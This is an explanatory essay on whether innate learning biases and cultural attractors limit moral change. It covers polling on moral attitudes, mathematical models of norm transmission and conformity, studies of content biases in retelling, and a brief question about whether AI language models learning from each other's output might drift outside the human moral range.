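# Cultural attractors and innate learning biases as limits on moral change

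## What it means for moral change to have limits

Moral norms are rules about how people may or must behave, and people learn most of the content of these rules from those around them. Because every generation has to learn them afresh, the rules can change, sometimes a great deal within one lifetime. Some philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists think this change has limits because human minds have innate biases that make some norms easier to learn, remember and pass on than others. On their view, these biases restrict, more or less tightly, which moralities a population can end up with. The idea draws on the study of cultural evolution (how ideas and practices change as people pass them on) and on moral nativism, the view that part of the psychology behind morality is unlearned.

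Opinion polls in the United States give a sense of how fast moral change can be. In 1958, 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black people and white people. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports 94% approval in 2021. Some of that shift came from older people dying and younger people with different views replacing them, but the figures by age limit how much this can explain. Everyone who was 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when no adult age group had an approval rate above 64%. In 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved. Unless deaths and immigration greatly changed the make-up of that group, at least about a quarter of its members must have changed their minds as adults, or changed what they were willing to tell a pollster.

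Public opinion can also reverse. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to about 65% in May 2026. The drop is small for a poll with a margin of error of four points either way, but the share of adults who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71% to 62%.

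Genes cannot explain movements like these. A woman who changes her mind at fifty has the genes she had at twenty, and *The cultural evolution of technology* names speed as the big difference between cultural and genetic evolution. (Speed needs some care, though. *The pace of cultural evolution*, which compares changes in human tools with changes in animal bodies, finds that rates of cultural change look higher the shorter the period of measurement. Tools are not norms, but sixty steep years in a poll are probably a poor guide to the next six hundred.)

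People must learn much of the content of their morality, but this doesn't mean they could learn and pass on any content. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz reject the assumption that if evolved psychology has more influence, culture must have less. People learn their language from others, and languages change and differ enormously, but a language that children could not learn would die out with its first speakers. They expect that tunes must similarly be singable and moral systems acceptable to the people who adopt them, though it is unclear how many moral systems this rules out.

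### Norms, culture and innateness

A norm is a rule about what may or must be done that members of a group learn, follow and enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses the term broadly, to include both rules against theft and promise-breaking and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Gossip, open disapproval or a refusal to cooperate can be enough to enforce a norm, even without a court.

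Researchers disagree about what distinguishes moral norms from other norms. Dale (2022), who defends innate moral biases in *The evolution of moral belief*, argues that the difference is one of degree and probably depends on how strongly people feel about a violation. He cites findings that people in India treat as moral some rules about food, sex and clothing that most Americans regard as conventions. A study of the limits on moral change doesn't need a sharp distinction between moral and other norms, since the same rule can be moral in one place and conventional in another.

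Every known society has norms, so many researchers think the capacity for them is innate even though the rules themselves are not. In an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, one innate mechanism detects signs that a norm is in force and infers its content. Another stores the norm and motivates people to comply with it and to punish those who break it. The store starts out more or less empty and fills with the norms that the local community enforces.

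A capacity to learn norms does not by itself put any particular limit on moral change. If it were perfectly neutral, people could learn any rule simple enough to grasp. Tendencies to copy the majority or people of high status would not limit the content of norms either, because they favour whatever norms those people happen to hold. Content is limited only if learners treat some norms differently because of what the norms require, a tendency that scholars of culture call content bias.

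Evolutionary researchers commonly define culture as information that people acquire through social learning. Nettle and Heintz find this definition both too broad and too narrow. It would count the location of the cheese in the fridge as culture whenever one partner tells the other where it is. It would also miss some differences between populations, such as people in Japan sitting lower than people in Europe, which is partly due to lower chairs and not to learning from other sitters. Nettle and Heintz propose that culture consists of beliefs, practices or representations that are widespread in one population, different from those in other populations, and somewhat stable over time. Under this definition, a private scruple becomes part of a culture gradually, as others adopt it.

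Cultural evolution is the change in this stock of beliefs and practices over time, whether or not the change is an improvement. It happens in cycles. One person does or says something, a second perceives it, interprets it and acts in turn, and a third does the same with the second person's action. Each person may alter the content only slightly.

"Innate" is easier to misunderstand than the other terms. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers uses it to mean "unlearned" and warns that reading it as "unalterable" is a fallacy. People have an innate aversion to bitter tastes, for instance, but many come to enjoy bitter things. An innate property may be a starting setting that experience later changes, or a lasting tendency that a person can override with effort.

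Some philosophers and biologists, most forcefully Paul Griffiths, would rather drop the word "innate" because they think it conflates three ideas: that a trait develops regardless of environment, that all normal members of the species have it, and that it has a function. Samuels (2016), in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, reviews experiments in which Griffiths and his colleagues tested how these ideas affect people's judgments of innateness. Participants read a description of a bird species and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the male's song was innate. The descriptions varied in whether a bird's song depended on what it had heard when young, whether all the males sang the same song, and whether the song was useful to them. Ratings were higher when the song did not depend on early experience and, separately, when all the males sang the same song.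 Whether the song was useful made little or no difference.

The worry is that people hear that every society has a certain norm, call it innate, and then conclude that nobody can change it. Samuels replies that the experiments tested which facts lead people to call a trait innate, but not what people infer once they have called it that. This seems right about the experiments, but the reasoning from universal to innate to unchangeable is easy enough to fall into when arguing about morality that it is worth defining "innate" to rule it out. A learning bias is innate if it develops without being learned from others. Finding it in every society is evidence that it is innate, but not very strong evidence on its own. As Dale notes, all known cultures control fire, and nobody concludes that humans have an instinct for using it.

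The definition includes "from others" because learning biases that people picked up from their culture could change along with it, and so could any limits those biases set. This possibility remains open. Heyes (2023) calls researchers "norm psychologists" if they think the mental processes behind normative behaviour are specialised and genetically inherited. Her own theory of "cognitive gadgets" holds that cultural evolution can build specialised mental mechanisms, as it plainly has for reading, and that individuals acquire them through general-purpose learning. If the biases in moral learning are gadgets, they might still limit moral change for a few generations, but they could not do so over the long run.

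### Three strengths of the claim

"Moral change has limits" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a critic means.

The strongest reading is that people cannot learn certain norms, whatever their upbringing. This is trivially true of a rule with ten million clauses. The more interesting version concerns norms that are simple to state but that people still could not adopt because of what they demand. The closest theory is moral grammar, which John Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others modelled on Noam Chomsky's account of language. It holds that children have a specialised moral competence, with enough innate structure to make up for how little evidence they get about the rules around them. Some of its advocates add that a few specific norms may also be innate, perhaps those against incest or intentional harm. Even this would not make opposing norms unlearnable,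 because a child could start out with a norm against harm and still learn a long list of exceptions from a warlike community.

On a more modest reading, people can learn the norm but it does not last. A determined founder might teach it to a generation of followers, whose children then soften it, reinterpret it or let it lapse. Nettle and Heintz describe the general mechanism, in which small alterations by many people gradually move a tradition towards forms that suit human thinking and motivation. Such forms are called attractors, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains as points on which people's changes tend to converge as they pass something on. Giroux (2011), in *The Origin of Moral Norms*, defends a "moderate nativism" that roughly fits this reading, since it holds that emotional dispositions constrain how moral norms develop through history.

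The claim that a moral rule does not last is incomplete without a time period and conditions. A state with police and schools can keep an unpopular rule going for decades. People who call a rule unstable presumably mean that it would decay once the pressure was removed, or that it needs far more pressure than its rivals do. Either claim is much harder to check than whether the rule survived.

The weakest reading of the claim that moral change has limits is that some norms are only rarer than they would otherwise be. Sripada calls his version the Innate Biases Model, which Dale adopts. It holds that innate structure makes some moral norms "more likely relative to the case in which the bias is absent". Incest is the standard example. Almost every recorded society has some norm against it, but the Bedouins of the Arabian Peninsula encourage marriage between first cousins, while other peoples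 extend the ban to the whole tribe. A bias would explain why such norms are so common, and local history would explain which relationships each society prohibits.

A claim about rarity is hard to refute, since no single society can be a counterexample. Dale recognises this and says what would count against his claim. If one culture had taboos about food, sex and clothing while another had taboos about the colour teal, the hair in a person's left eyebrow and the angle of the feet, and most cultures differed this wildly, there would be no reason to posit innate biases about food, sex or clothing. The test is fair but easy to pass, because everybody eats, nearly everybody has some interest in sex, and both cause quarrels, so even unbiased learners would probably end up with rules about them. The telling evidence has to come from which foods and which partners people forbid.

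The claims about stability and rarity are closely related. Suppose that societies without a given norm adopt it after A generations on average, and that societies with the norm keep it for L generations on average. In the long run, the share of societies with the norm at any one time will be L/(A + L). If A is 20 and L is 5, one society in five will have the norm. A bias that halves L lowers the share to about 11%, and one that cuts L to a single generation lowers it to below 5%. (These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the fact that real societies copy one another.) A norm that never lasts is therefore an extreme case of a rare norm. But a norm can also be rare because a bias makes people slow to adopt it, even if the bias does nothing to dislodge it afterwards. Such a norm could spread widely after one unusual event, such as a conquest or a new religion, and then stay.

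Most defenders of limits hold one of the two weaker views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the better-developed family of theories gives the innate capacity little or no specific moral content, perhaps with some learning biases added. An entry on moral development in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that today's nativists leave cultural learning a role in elaborating whatever is innate. Nettle and Heintz go further and assess the strength of the constraint separately for each domain, since psychology may lead every community to nearly the same result in some domains and hardly constrain the outcome in others. The objection that people can learn almost anything, given the right upbringing, therefore doesn't apply to most defenders of limits. The more serious opposition comes from researchers who think that children work out norms with general-purpose reasoning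 and have no specifically moral biases, so whatever societies have in common must come from common circumstances.

### The human moral range

If moral change has limits, they are the boundaries of the human moral range, which is the set of moral systems that human populations have held or could stably hold. The systems they have held vary widely. On harm alone, Dale's survey includes societies that forbid nearly all of it, societies that allow it against outsiders, and societies that allow it against some of their own members, such as women or disabled people. Others practise ritual cannibalism or scarification, which they may not regard as harm.

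The range of moralities that populations could hold is wider than the range on record, and it can't be inferred from the record. Every current norm was once new, and a complete survey of human societies made the year before it appeared would not have included it. A norm may be missing from the ethnographies because human learners would never keep it, because no one has tried it, or because the people who tried it left no account. What a population could hold also depends on its circumstances, since a morality that is unworkable for foragers may be quite stable in a rich city. The range consists of whole moral systems, so each rule in a system might be found in some society even though no population has ever held, or could hold, the combination.

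A morality can fall within the range that humans can sustain without being good. The range includes the near-universal disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958, the near-universal approval of it in 2021, and codes that permit violence against women. A morality that humans could not sustain would not necessarily be wrong, since it might require more impartiality than people can keep up.

### Learners of another kind

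All of this concerns human learners, but language models, the sort of AI behind chatbots, also learn from human culture. Developers train them in two broad stages. In the first, the model receives an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each next word or fragment of a word from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including moral argument, in almost any voice. In the second stage, people, or other models working from written instructions, judge its answers, automatic checks score some of them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answers that did well more likely. The model does not grow up in either stage as a child does, with a child's emotions and dependence on the people around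 it.

Such a system takes in the products of human moral learning, possibly without the innate biases that helped shape them. If it and its successors kept learning from one another's output, would their norms stay within the human moral range, or drift to moralities that no human population has held?

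## How norms are rebuilt each time they are learned

According to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory, learners reconstruct most of what they learn from partial evidence, and they nearly always change it a little. If their changes tend in the same direction, a form can stay common for centuries although no copy of it is faithful. On this account, children grow up speaking, cooking and condemning much as their parents did, often without copying them accurately.

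### Copying and reconstruction

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, illustrate this with the word "red". The word covers a region of colours with vague edges, but every speaker has a best example in mind. A child learning the word shifts her idea of red towards the shades that her colour vision makes stand out, rather than copying the first example she is shown or averaging all of them. Because colour vision differs little from person to person, children who saw quite different samples end up with nearly the same idea of red. Many other languages also have a word for it. Colour vision does not make the shades called "crimson" and "indigo" stand out in this way, and the meanings of those words vary more between speakers and between languages.

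According to the theory, learners can keep a tradition stable by departing from what their models do. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, students tend to write it correctly in their notes, and the standard spelling survives because they didn't copy the lecturer exactly. If people could only preserve what they received, a teacher's slip would become the model for everyone who came after, and the tradition would be lost as slips accumulated.

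Moral rules are at least as hard to copy as the meanings of words. The adults of a village might hold that people must not lie, except to comfort the dying, to get a better price at market or to mislead an official from outside. Nobody states this rule to a child. She gets scolded for saying that she fed the goats when she didn't, hears neighbours praise an aunt who told a dying man that his son was on his way, and watches her father deceive a tax collector without anyone objecting. Several rules fit these episodes. She might conclude that lying is wrong unless it is kind, while her brother concludes that it is wrong within the family. If most children in the village learn a simpler rule than their parents', the exceptions will disappear over the generations, even if every parent wants to keep them.

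Some things pass on more or less intact. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that getting nine out of ten moves right does not produce most of a Windsor knot, so a learner has little choice but to copy the whole sequence. Scribes copied *The Canterbury Tales* by hand faithfully enough for researchers to reconstruct which manuscript came from which. A moral tradition can involve both copying and rebuilding. A commandment that children learn by heart may keep its wording for two thousand years while each generation works out again what counts as stealing.

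In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test whether reconstruction alone could keep a tradition stable. They scattered 100 items at random over a square, where an item's position stood for its features, such as the length and width of an arrowhead. In each round, 100 new items replaced the old ones, and each took its position from a randomly chosen old item, with some change. In one version, the changes were small and had no preferred direction, like copying errors. The population held together from one round to the next but drifted over thousands of rounds, even when the errors were tiny. In another version, the changes could be large but tended to point towards the centre, and the population gathered there and stayed.

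The programmers built in the pull towards the centre, so the simulation shows only that shared changes are sufficient for stability. It doesn't show whether people's changes to norms lean the same way. A further run mixed the two kinds of change. The smaller the copying errors were, the more the pull affected items, even though accurate copying might be expected to fix items wherever they happened to be. This happened because the pull was stronger near the centre, and items that had got there seldom moved out of its reach.

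### The matrix of impacts

Claidière and colleagues also offer what they describe as a rudimentary sketch of a mathematical model, called an evolutionary causal matrix. It is a table of how many new items of each type one existing item brings about, on average, in the next round. Their example is the Latin word "data", which English speakers borrowed and came to pronounce in two ways.

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
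|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" adds | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" adds | 0.1 | 5 |

Both pronunciations are equally good at producing more of themselves, but they differ in how often each gives rise to the other. Someone who hears "dar-ta" may well say "day-ta", because it fits the sound patterns of English better, while the reverse seldom happens.

The share of any type A in the next round follows from the table:

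$$F_A(t+1) = \frac{\sum_i F_i(t)\, I_{iA}}{\sum_i F_i(t) \sum_j I_{ij}}$$

Here F_i(t) is the share of items that belong to type i in round t, and I_iA is the impact of type i on type A, the number of new A items that one item of type i adds. The numerator adds up the new A items from every type, including A itself, weighted by how common each type is. The denominator does the same for the new items of every type j, so the result is A's share of all new items.

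Suppose that 999 utterances in 1,000 are "dar-ta" and one is "day-ta". The 999 add 4,995 new "dar-ta" and 3,996 new "day-ta", while the single "day-ta" adds 0.1 new "dar-ta" and 5 new "day-ta". "Day-ta" goes from 0.1% to 44% of utterances in one round. It reaches 61% in the second round and 70% in the third, then climbs more slowly. After 40 rounds the population has settled at 86% "day-ta".

The same arithmetic applies to norms. Let E be the village's elaborate rule about lying, with all its exceptions, and let S be the simple rule that lying is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each instance of E adds 2 new instances of E and 1 of S, because some learners miss the exceptions. Each instance of S adds 2 of S but only 0.1 of E, because few learners who hear the simple rule will come up with exactly those exceptions. The table gives the percentage of E in two populations, one that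 starts with only E and one that starts with only S.

| Round | Share of E, starting from all E | Share of E, starting from all S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 5 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 23% |
| Long run | 24% | 24% |

Both populations end at about 24% E and 76% S, as would any other starting mixture. The simple rule, S, ends up more common because a third of the items E adds are S, while very few of the items S adds are E. Each instance of either rule adds two of its own kind, but an instance of E also adds one S, for a total of 3, and an instance of S adds only 0.1 E, for a total of 2.1.

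When two forms copy themselves equally well, as here, the long-run ratio between them is the square root of the ratio between their impacts on each other. For S and E that is the square root of 1/0.1, or about 3.2 to 1. The shared rate of copying doesn't affect this ratio. If each instance added 20 of its own kind instead of 2, the population would still end at 24% E and 76% S, though it would take about ten times as long. Better schooling that helped every rule equally would therefore delay the change without altering where it ends. If schooling favoured the elaborate rule, so that E added 3 of its own kind while everything else stayed the same, E would settle at about 52%.

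The elaborate rule never dies out in this example, but it ends up below the 50% share it would have if learners strayed equally often in both directions. The weakest claim about limits on moral change is that a norm will be less common in this way. A norm disappears only under stronger assumptions, for instance if the people who hold it keep changing it into other norms and nobody ever changes another norm back into it.

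Other matrices don't lead every population to the same outcome. Claidière and colleagues describe one in which each item adds one of its own kind and removes 0.1 of its rival. The form that starts out ahead then drives out the other, much as it would if people preferred to copy the majority. Two societies with identical learners could therefore keep opposite norms indefinitely only because they started differently. The matrix also treats the impacts as fixed, but those of a moral rule surely change. The exception for tax collectors, for example, would become harder to learn if the collectors stopped coming.

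### Guided variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, had a model of shared changes in the 1980s. They called the process guided variation. People learn a form from someone else, alter it in a shared direction by trial and error or by reasoning, and pass on the altered form. In the simplest case, let p be the share of people who hold the favoured form and let a be the share of the others who change to it in each round. The new share is then

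p' = p + a(1 − p).

This is a simplified version of the causal matrix. Each item has exactly one successor, the favoured form always produces itself, and the other form turns into the favoured one with probability a. If a is 0.1 and nobody holds the favoured form at the start, its share rises to 10%, then 19%, then 27%, and passes half in the seventh round. The share keeps rising towards 100% because nobody ever changes back. If a fraction c of holders lose the favoured form in each round, its share settles at a/(a + c) instead, which is about 91% when a is 0.1 and c is 0.01. The long-run share of people who hold the form depends on the balance between gaining and losing it, just as the long-run share of societies with a norm did.

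Nobody held the form at the start, so nobody could have copied it, yet a tenth of the population held it after one round. Content bias could not have produced this change, because it can only favour ideas that are already present.

Researchers disagree about whether guided variation is the same as cultural attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi think they are identical, at least if attraction means only the changes that learners make. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, objects that guided variation assumes people first learn a form accurately and then modify it, perhaps for years, whereas in Sperber's theory people change the form as they learn it. Acerbi has since moved away from his earlier view. He and later colleagues note that guided variation usually means learning that improves people's chances of surviving and reproducing, while shared changes can come from anything, including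 a quirk of memory.

The equation only compares what goes into a round with what comes out, so it doesn't distinguish between changing a norm while learning it and revising it later. That difference matters when deciding where to look for the causes of change. A girl who misses the exceptions to a rule about lying has changed the rule while learning it. A man who learned at ten that interracial marriage was wrong, and decided at forty that it wasn't, learned the norm well enough but later revised it, so an experiment on how children interpret rules would do little to explain his change of mind.

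### Is selection a kind of attraction?

Norms also spread when people choose among existing versions without changing them. Parents naming a baby, for example, mostly pick a name already in use and seldom alter it. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat this as a typical case of cultural selection, in which people pass on variants intact and adopt some more often than others.

Claidière and colleagues regard selection as a special case of attraction, in which the impacts of different forms on each other in their matrix are close to zero. Suppose one form adds 4 of its own kind, its rival adds 5, and each adds only 0.001 of the other. The rival takes over because it reproduces faster, and the frequency equation reduces to the one biologists use for natural selection.

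Acerbi and Mesoudi accept this as mathematics, but they object that "attraction" now covers every directional cultural change, including changes that occur because people copy the prestigious or follow the majority. They see little use for a second name for cultural evolution, since researchers in that field had already modelled all these processes separately. They would keep "attraction" for the changes that learners make to what they learn. In their view, traditions lie on a scale from pure copying with selection to pure reconstruction, and researchers have to find out where a given tradition falls.

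The narrower usage seems better for studying limits on moral change, because selection and reconstruction can do different things. Reconstruction can bring back a norm after the last person who held it has died, but selection cannot, however much people would have liked the norm. If children tend to turn a harsh rule into a milder one, a government that silences everyone who holds the milder rule will have to keep doing so, because each new generation will produce more people who hold it.

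When the two processes pull in different directions, the result generally depends on their relative strength, though Joseph Henrich and Boyd built a model in which selection alone determines the outcome between strong attractors. It is often hard to tell which process is at work, partly because the answer depends on how much detail the researcher records. The plot of *Cinderella* survives nearly every retelling but the sentences hardly ever do, so the story counts as copied if one records the plot and as rebuilt if one records the wording. Similarly, an anthropologist who recorded only that the villagers condemn lying might report three hundred years of faithful transmission, while a colleague who recorded the exceptions to that rule might find that hardly any had survived three generations.

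The simulations by Acerbi and colleagues suggest two tests for distinguishing reconstruction, in which learners change what they learn, from selection, in which they choose among variants. When a population started far from the centre, reconstruction at first produced new items that differed a great deal from the old ones they came from, and the differences shrank as the population approached the centre. Under selection, the population approached in small, even steps. Selection also worked faster in larger populations, which were more likely to contain a good variant to choose, while reconstruction took about the same time whatever the population's size. Both tests would be hard to apply to the history of morals, because records of both what a learner heard and what she then told her own children are rare.

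### Do attractors explain anything?

Some critics think the theory is circular. In their view, theorists explain why a norm is common and lasting by calling it an attractor, then define an attractor as a form that is common and lasting.

Sperber conceded in 1996 that to say there is an attractor "is not to give a causal explanation". In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz compare an attractor to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy, which accurately describes a pattern but causes nothing. The causal explanation comes from factors of attraction, the causes in people's minds or surroundings that push the changes people make to what they learn in a particular direction. Scott-Phillips and colleagues add that biologists faced a similar charge over "the survival of the fittest", and answered it by explaining in each case which trait helped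 which organism, and how.

Their best example is a prediction about painting. A direct gaze holds attention more than an averted one. If painters and buyers share this preference, portraits should gradually turn to face the viewer wherever conventions about the sitter's gaze relax. Olivier Morin found this trend in European portraits of the Renaissance and Korean portraits of the Joseon dynasty. The psychology was known independently of the paintings, so the explanation could have failed. In a weaker example, they trace the popular belief that genetically modified food is a health risk to an intuition that living things have fixed essences, but researchers proposed this cause after the belief was widespread.

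The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it also means more work for anyone who applies the theory to morals. The numbers for E and S would explain nothing if someone had chosen them to fit the village's history. To test them, a researcher would have to teach people the elaborate rule and count how many passed on the simple one, then do the reverse, and only then compare the predicted shares with the real ones.

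Buskell raises a different problem, which is that theorists use "attractor" in four ways. The word can refer to a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that is becoming more common, or the mixture at which a population settles. These coincide in simple cases, but Buskell shows that they can differ, using a model of smoking that Nicolas Claidière and Sperber published in 2007. In the model, new smokers choose someone to learn from, preferring people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, and then shift from that person's number towards either light or heavy smoking. The population clusters at the light and heavy ends if learners have no such preference, but at ten if the preference is strong enough, even though their tendency to shift away from ten is the same in both cases.

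The invented village has the same ambiguity. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. In a population that starts with only the simple rule (S), the elaborate rule (E) rises from nothing to 24%. E is therefore the attractor by their definition, although an instance of E is ten times as likely to turn into S as an instance of S is to turn into E. For a claim about limits, it is more useful to define an attractor by the pattern in learners' changes, because that pattern stays the same whatever mixture of norms a society has inherited. Under that definition, however, a norm can be an attractor without being common if enough people have reasons to choose its rivals.

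In a companion paper, *Cultural Attractor Theory and Explanation* (2017), Buskell says the theory's explanatory aims remain unclear and proposes to rebuild it as a theory of forces.

### Causes outside the mind

Scott-Phillips and colleagues insist that cultural attraction was never a theory about innate biases. Many readers have taken it for one because most published examples of factors of attraction are universal features of human psychology, such as colour vision or the interest in faces. The researchers sort the factors by whether they lie in the mind or in the surroundings, and by how widely people share them. The preference for direct gaze is psychological and universal, while a football team's knowledge of its own weaknesses is psychological and local. Among factors in the surroundings, the length of the day affects people everywhere, while the plants that grow in one valley, which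 may shape its medicine, affect only the people there.

A psychological factor need not be innate. Learning to read, for example, changes people's tastes in stories. Other causes are historical. Claidière and colleagues mention shamanism and the use of hallucinogenic plants, which can exist separately but help sustain each other, because the shaman gives the visions a meaning and the visions serve as evidence of the shaman's powers. Similarly, human vision does little to fix the meaning of the word "indigo", but the word can get a stable meaning from indigo-dyed cloth where people wear it.

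Force can also make a practice widespread. Buskell uses Morin's example of the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back, which the Qing dynasty imposed on all its subjects on pain of death. The haircut spread because of this threat, not because of any feature of human learning. Because groups enforce their norms, such causes must be common in the history of morals.

Buskell argued in a 2017 talk that the theory should nonetheless give psychological factors a privileged place in its explanations. Whether or not that is a good general policy, the difference between causes matters a great deal for the limits of moral change. Suppose that hunting peoples on several continents all come to require hunters to share large kills. They might share a bias that makes such a rule easy to learn. Or, because meat spoils in a few days and every hunter has bad weeks, unbiased learners could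 arrive at the same rule by noticing what happens to those who don't share. The matrix would look the same in both cases. But a freezer in every house would remove the second cause, while the bias would still be pulling people back towards sharing a century later.

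## Which moral content people keep and pass on

Learners who rebuild a norm from partial evidence can end up with one that nobody taught them. Often, though, learners encounter two complete norms and adopt one. A young man who moves from a village where cousins marry to a town where they don't can choose between two existing rules. If people in his position share a content bias towards one of the rules, that rule can spread through their choices alone.

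### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose that a share p of a population holds the favoured norm and everyone else holds its rival. Each learner meets two people at random. If both hold the same norm, the learner adopts it. If they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), the learner chooses the favoured norm with probability (1 + B)/2. B measures the strength of the bias, from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (the favoured norm every time). The new share is p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 + B)/2, which simplifies to

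p' = p + Bp(1 − p).

If nobody holds the norm, p is 0 and stays at 0, however strong the bias.

Content bias is also slow to spread a rare norm. If B is 0.1, learners who see both norms choose the favoured one 55 times in 100. When only 1% of people hold that norm at the start, fewer than 2 learners in 100 see both, so it gains only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round. It reaches about 3% after 10 rounds and 15% after 30, passes half at about the 48th round, and takes about 92 rounds to reach 99%. In the earlier example of guided variation, a form that nobody held at the start passed half in seven rounds.

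How long 48 rounds take depends on how often people choose. If they settle on a norm once, in childhood, and a generation lasts 25 years, the norm takes 1,200 years to spread to half the population. If they reconsider every year, it takes 48 years. With B at 0.01, spreading that far would take about 460 rounds.

### When a slight preference is enough

People also care about what others do, and it isn't obvious that a slight preference for one norm would survive a strong tendency to follow the majority. Acerbi and de Courson, in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, studied this in a model where each learner looks at three people and adopts whatever most of them do. In addition, a fraction α of learners switch to the favoured form in each round. If p is again the share who hold that form, the change in p per round is

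α(1 − p) − p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the gain from people who switch, and the second is the loss to conformity, which works against the favoured form as long as it is in the minority. Dividing both terms by 1 − p shows that the form becomes more common whenever α is greater than p(1 − 2p). That expression has a maximum of 1/8, at p = 1/4. So if more than 1/8 of learners switch in each round, the favoured form takes over from any starting value of p.

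Below that threshold, the outcome depends on how common the favoured form is at the start. If α is 0.05, a favoured form that starts out rare climbs to about 6% and stays there, because people return to the majority form as fast as they leave it. If it starts above 44%, it spreads to everyone. Acerbi and de Courson suggest that this could explain some sudden cultural changes. A preference might strengthen for decades with little visible effect, then cross the threshold, after which the favoured form spreads to the whole population.

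A preference that makes an eighth of the population switch in every round is fairly strong. Weak preferences do better in the other versions of the model. When learners copy prestigious people instead of the majority, the favoured form always wins in the end, and it wins sooner when prestige counts for more. Prestigious people in the model are no more likely than others to hold the favoured form, so their influence makes its share fluctuate more, but only the preference pushes it consistently in one direction. The favoured form also wins if the trait comes in degrees and learners adopt roughly the average of what they see, since averaging doesn't pull the trait towards either end. A slight preference might therefore gradually change how much of a kill a hunter must share, yet fail to overturn a yes-or-no rule about whether cousins may marry.

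Learners in this model can adopt a norm that nobody around them holds, so their preference resembles guided variation more than choice among existing norms. A rare norm would do worse if learners could only choose among existing ones. If Bp(1 − p) replaces α(1 − p), the favoured norm spreads only when p is above (1 − B)/2. With B at 0.1 and full conformity, a norm held by fewer than 45% of people would die out even though people prefer it.

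The model also implies that how common a norm is across societies is weak evidence of how strongly people are drawn to it. Acerbi and de Courson point out that even a weak preference can make a norm almost universal if the preference is stable and people share it, so researchers have to measure preferences directly.

### Attention, memory and retelling

A story or rule spreads only if people choose to receive it, remember it and choose to pass it on. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas proposed these three phases because experiments had mostly tested memory alone. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, used them to sort the evidence on several biases.

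| Kind of content | Choosing what to receive | Remembering | Choosing what to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally arousing | Advantage | Advantage | Mixed results |
| Negative | Some advantage | Advantage, with exceptions | Depends on the audience |
| About threats | Advantage in attention | Advantage | Mixed results |
| About social relationships | Likely, but few direct tests | Advantage | No advantage over threats in the only study |
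| Fits a stereotype | Unclear | Slight disadvantage for individuals | Advantage when people mean to communicate |
| Slightly counterintuitive, such as a ghost that walks through walls | No evidence reviewed | Advantage in some contexts | No evidence reviewed |

The entry for arousing content in the last column follows Stubbersfield's detailed discussion of that phase. In his conclusion, he is more confident and describes the evidence as particularly strong in all three phases.

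The phases need separate tests because people don't always pass on what they notice and remember. Bad news catches attention and is easy to remember, but people prefer to tell strangers something pleasant and save negative stories for friends, apparently to manage the impression they make. Individuals remember surprising exceptions to a stereotype slightly better than details that fit it, but when people pass information along a chain and are trying to make themselves understood, they tend to lose the exceptions and keep the stereotype.

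The best evidence on moral information in the first phase comes from studies of how people form impressions. In these studies, people are more interested in whether a stranger is honest or kind than in whether he is competent. This suggests that people are ready to listen to moral gossip, though it doesn't show which moral opinions they take from it.

The phases also correspond roughly to the difference between choosing a story and rebuilding it from memory. Selecting a story to read or share doesn't change it, but remembering it can. In one chain experiment that Stubbersfield describes, ambiguous events became more negative as people retold them. Someone who forwards a message with a click doesn't need to remember it, so a bias in memory may matter less online than it did when people passed stories on by word of mouth.

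### Disgusting stories and virtuous ones

Much of the experimental work on emotion uses urban legends, lurid stories that people tell as true about a friend of a friend. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) asked 63 Duke University students to rate 112 legends, 76 of which contained something disgusting. The students were more willing to pass on the more disgusting legends, though this effect was clear only when the statistical model also accounted for factors such as plausibility. In the fullest model, the coefficient for disgust was 0.27, compared with 0.34 for plausibility and 0.49 for interest. Containing a moral lesson made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because the legends scored an average of only 2.6 out of 7 for having one.

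A second study gives better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers varied how disgusting the stories were. They chose 12 legends at random and wrote three versions of each. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. Depending on the version, he notices the smell and doesn't drink, drinks the soda, or swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 legends at the same level of disgust. Willingness to pass the legends on was 0.71 points higher for the most disgusting versions than for the mildest, but no higher for the middle versions than for the mildest. The most disgusting version scored higher than the mildest in 10 of the 12 legends.

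Both studies relied on what students said they would do. In a third study, Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten websites about urban legends listed each of the 76 disgusting stories. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with a rat, raised a story's chance of being listed on one more site by about 20%.

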